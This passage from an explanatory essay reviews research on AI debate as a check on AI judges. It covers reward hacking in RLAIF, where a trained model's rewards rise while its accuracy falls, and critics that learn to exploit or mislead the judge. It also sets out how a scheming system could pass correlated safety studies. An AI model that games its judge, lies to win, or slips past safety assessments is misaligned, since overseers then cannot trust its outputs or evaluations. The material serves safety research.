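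Results from Carro and colleagues are a reason for caution about using AI stand-ins for human judges in general. Their human judges became more accurate after a debate, but their AI judges were mixed on the same material. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both models started far above the human judges, so they had less room to improve and more room to get worse. Even so, a judge that becomes less accurate after a debate is a poor model of these human judges.

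Panel voting made people more accurate, but no way of combining AI judges significantly improved on their earlier answers, even as the panels grew. When copies of the same model discussed a question, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The pattern reversed when the panel contained different models. Carro and colleagues conclude that their results raise concerns about leaving training entirely to automated judges.

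### Training with a critic in the loop

The debaters had not been trained on those judges' verdicts, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train debaters this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the rewards. Reward hacking means earning rewards by exploiting errors in how they are given.

A model called Alice answered a competition mathematics problem. In the ordinary version, a weaker model that stayed fixed during training judged Alice's final answer. In the debate version, the judge also read a critique from Bob, a copy of Alice in the role of critic. The judge voted eight times on each answer. If a fraction r of the votes favoured Alice, Alice received a reward of r and Bob received 1 − r. Averaging the votes reduces the judge's random errors but not its systematic ones.

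The researchers had an answer key, which they used to measure the results but kept out of the judge-based training. They also trained one system directly on the key to estimate the best result the judge-based methods could achieve.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge and the key, since (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45. This gain of two percentage points is small, and the results after the peak probably matter more. Without a critic, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell, as in the example of the judge with a 1% error. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained about as informative as before, and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak. This stability is valuable because a developer without an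 answer key can't know when to stop training.

Two further experiments strengthen the case for debate. In the first, Kenton and colleagues prevented the judge from reasoning before it voted. Its verdicts deteriorated faster, but letting Alice reply to Bob brought her accuracy almost back to the level she had reached with the better judge and a single critique. In the second, they instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but she learned to solve the problems during training anyway, apparently because that was an easier way to win. They acknowledge that an instruction is much easier to overcome than an aim acquired in training.

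*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had earlier reported a similar result. Its experiment used questions about long texts and assigned the debaters their answers, as in the experiments with human judges. In the 2026 experiment, Alice chose her own answer, which is closer to how a developer would use debate.

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters at about the same time on easier mathematics problems. In both projects, answers became more accurate, but the judge became less reliable and the critic learned to exploit it. Kenton and colleagues think this exploitation will happen unless the rules restrict the players.

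Answers can improve while the judge gets worse, because training depends on which answers the judge favours, not on how many it judges correctly. Suppose a hostile critic leaves the judge accepting only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. This judge is terrible, but a right answer still receives four times the reward of a wrong one on average. A judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 99% of a certain kind of wrong answer looks much better, but it trains the AI to give that kind of wrong answer.

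The restriction that worked for Kenton and colleagues was to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words. A developer could have noticed a problem without an answer key, because Bob was winning almost every debate, but confirming that the limit had fixed it required one. The limit also prevents critics from fully explaining some real errors, which take more than 150 words. In effect, the researchers found a systematic error in this judge and wrote a rule to contain it, which is how an explicit error model works.

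A debater may also learn from its rewards to behave differently from what its written instructions say. One set of instructions told Bob to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, while another told him to make the strongest case against Alice. After training he behaved the same way under both, because he earned a reward only when Alice lost. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may behave like a zealous lawyer, and even lie, because developers discard him after training and keep only Alice's first answer. But the judge then rules on that answer after an adversary has done his best to change the judge's mind, and the written instructions describe that adversary poorly.

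### Why a truthful critic may not be enough

The 2018 account of debate works as an error model only if someone can find the best objection and the judge responds to it. Kenton and colleagues tested these two abilities separately. When they used the answer key to reward Bob for classifying Alice's solutions as right or wrong, he learned to classify them reasonably well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. They suspect the judge was too noisy or too stubborn. A stubborn judge, like the one who believed that 91 was prime, can keep a false belief even when the critic is right.

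Another result suggests why systems so easily learn to exploit the judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained systems on only a fifth of the problems, those that learned from the answer key kept less of their gain on new problems than those that learned to please the judge. Mathematical skill may be specific to a type of problem, while a judge's weakness may be the same on every problem, as one would expect if its errors are systematic. A few exploitable questions in a large training set could therefore do harm well beyond those questions.

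The researchers also tried an idea close to amplification. They asked Alice to write her solution in short numbered steps so that the judge could check small pieces. Accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary version and eventually fell faster. Smaller judgments didn't protect the judge here, but the researchers think the format took up effort that Alice needed for mathematics, so this isn't much evidence against decomposition.

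It is still unclear how much the critic has to learn. Arcadia Alignment found that adding a critic to its search reversed the loss of accuracy on programming problems, but that selecting the critic's best arguments added almost nothing. But Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary tests that a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice didn't help. Perhaps an ordinary critic is enough for the best of 20 answers, while a long training run gives Alice time to find weaknesses that only an improving critic can expose. The results may also differ because the two projects used different models and tasks.

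Slower learning also complicates the comparison between debate and the ordinary version. To keep the two-player game stable, Kenton and colleagues made each learning step four times smaller, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. These changes alone could postpone the exploitation of the judge. But they checked that neither player was still clearly improving late in training, which makes it less likely that debate only delayed the collapse.

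### Tasks without a clear test of success

Competition mathematics has definite answers, so Kenton and colleagues could see which system was improving. Bowkis and colleagues consider work that is harder to mark. They examine a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to make their successors safe. They argue that even if the agents are not *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective, the plan could end with people confidently deploying a dangerous system.

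The argument begins with *fuzzy tasks*, which lack clear criteria for success. Some are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because people systematically misjudge them. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small, weak model reveals about a large, capable one. An AI trained on people's judgments about such tasks will learn their mistakes. It will also learn to avoid the errors that reviewers catch, so the remaining errors will be harder to find.

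People also make mistakes in research, and later work often corrects them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, until experiment and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues don't think researchers can count on correcting AI safety assessments in the same way, because they may discover that an assessment was overconfident only by releasing the unsafe system.

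An AI's mistakes may not resemble human ones. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, and a reviewer might not think to check for it. This is a problem for any error model that people build from their experience of one another.

Even correct pieces of research can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a company starts with even odds that its new system is scheming and runs ten studies. A harmless system always passes a study, while a scheming one passes half the time. If the studies are independent, a scheming system has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so after ten passes the company should put the risk at about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten studies rely on the same assumption about how such systems behave, and there is a one-in-five chance that it is false, in which case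 a scheming system would pass every study. A scheming system can still have a 50% chance of passing any single study, but its chance of passing all ten is now at least 20%, so the risk after ten passes is at least 0.2/(1 + 0.2), or about 17%.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing versions of debate and amplification cannot satisfactorily combine evidence of this kind. Debate usually breaks a claim into steps that together imply it, so a judge who gets every step right also gets the claim right. A safety assessment instead combines probabilities, and the result can be badly wrong even when every probability is right. Designing a protocol for the worst case, in which all ten studies fail together, would make ten studies count for no more than one.

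A good critic could point out the shared assumption, as Bob could challenge the honesty of the clerk who wrote all eleven swimming-pool records. This would help when somebody knows what the studies share, but some dependencies are unknown, and Bowkis and colleagues note that studies can be dependent as a group even when no two of them are. The judge would also have to estimate how likely the assumption is to be false, which is another fuzzy judgment. Bowkis and colleagues accept that breaking up a task is still useful if people judge the parts better than the whole, but consider it an open question how often this is true of alignment research.

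Debate training may be useful even if it doesn't solve this problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton want to use it to prevent an AI from learning, in ordinary work such as programming, that cheating is rewarded, since that lesson could spread to the rest of its behaviour. They don't expect the main benefit to come from training on questions about honesty or scheming. Even if the judge fails to recognize some good answers, it is enough for a critic to usually make cheating less rewarding than doing the work, and the mathematics results are encouraging on that point.

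To extend the experiments to fuzzy tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with small models and using a more powerful AI judge in place of an answer key. The experiments would then miss any weakness that the two judges share. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that only experts can judge, or research problems solved after the AI's training data ended. Such tests could measure how often a procedure corrects ignorance, but like the other experiments with an answer key, they can't include Ruth's vote on helmets.
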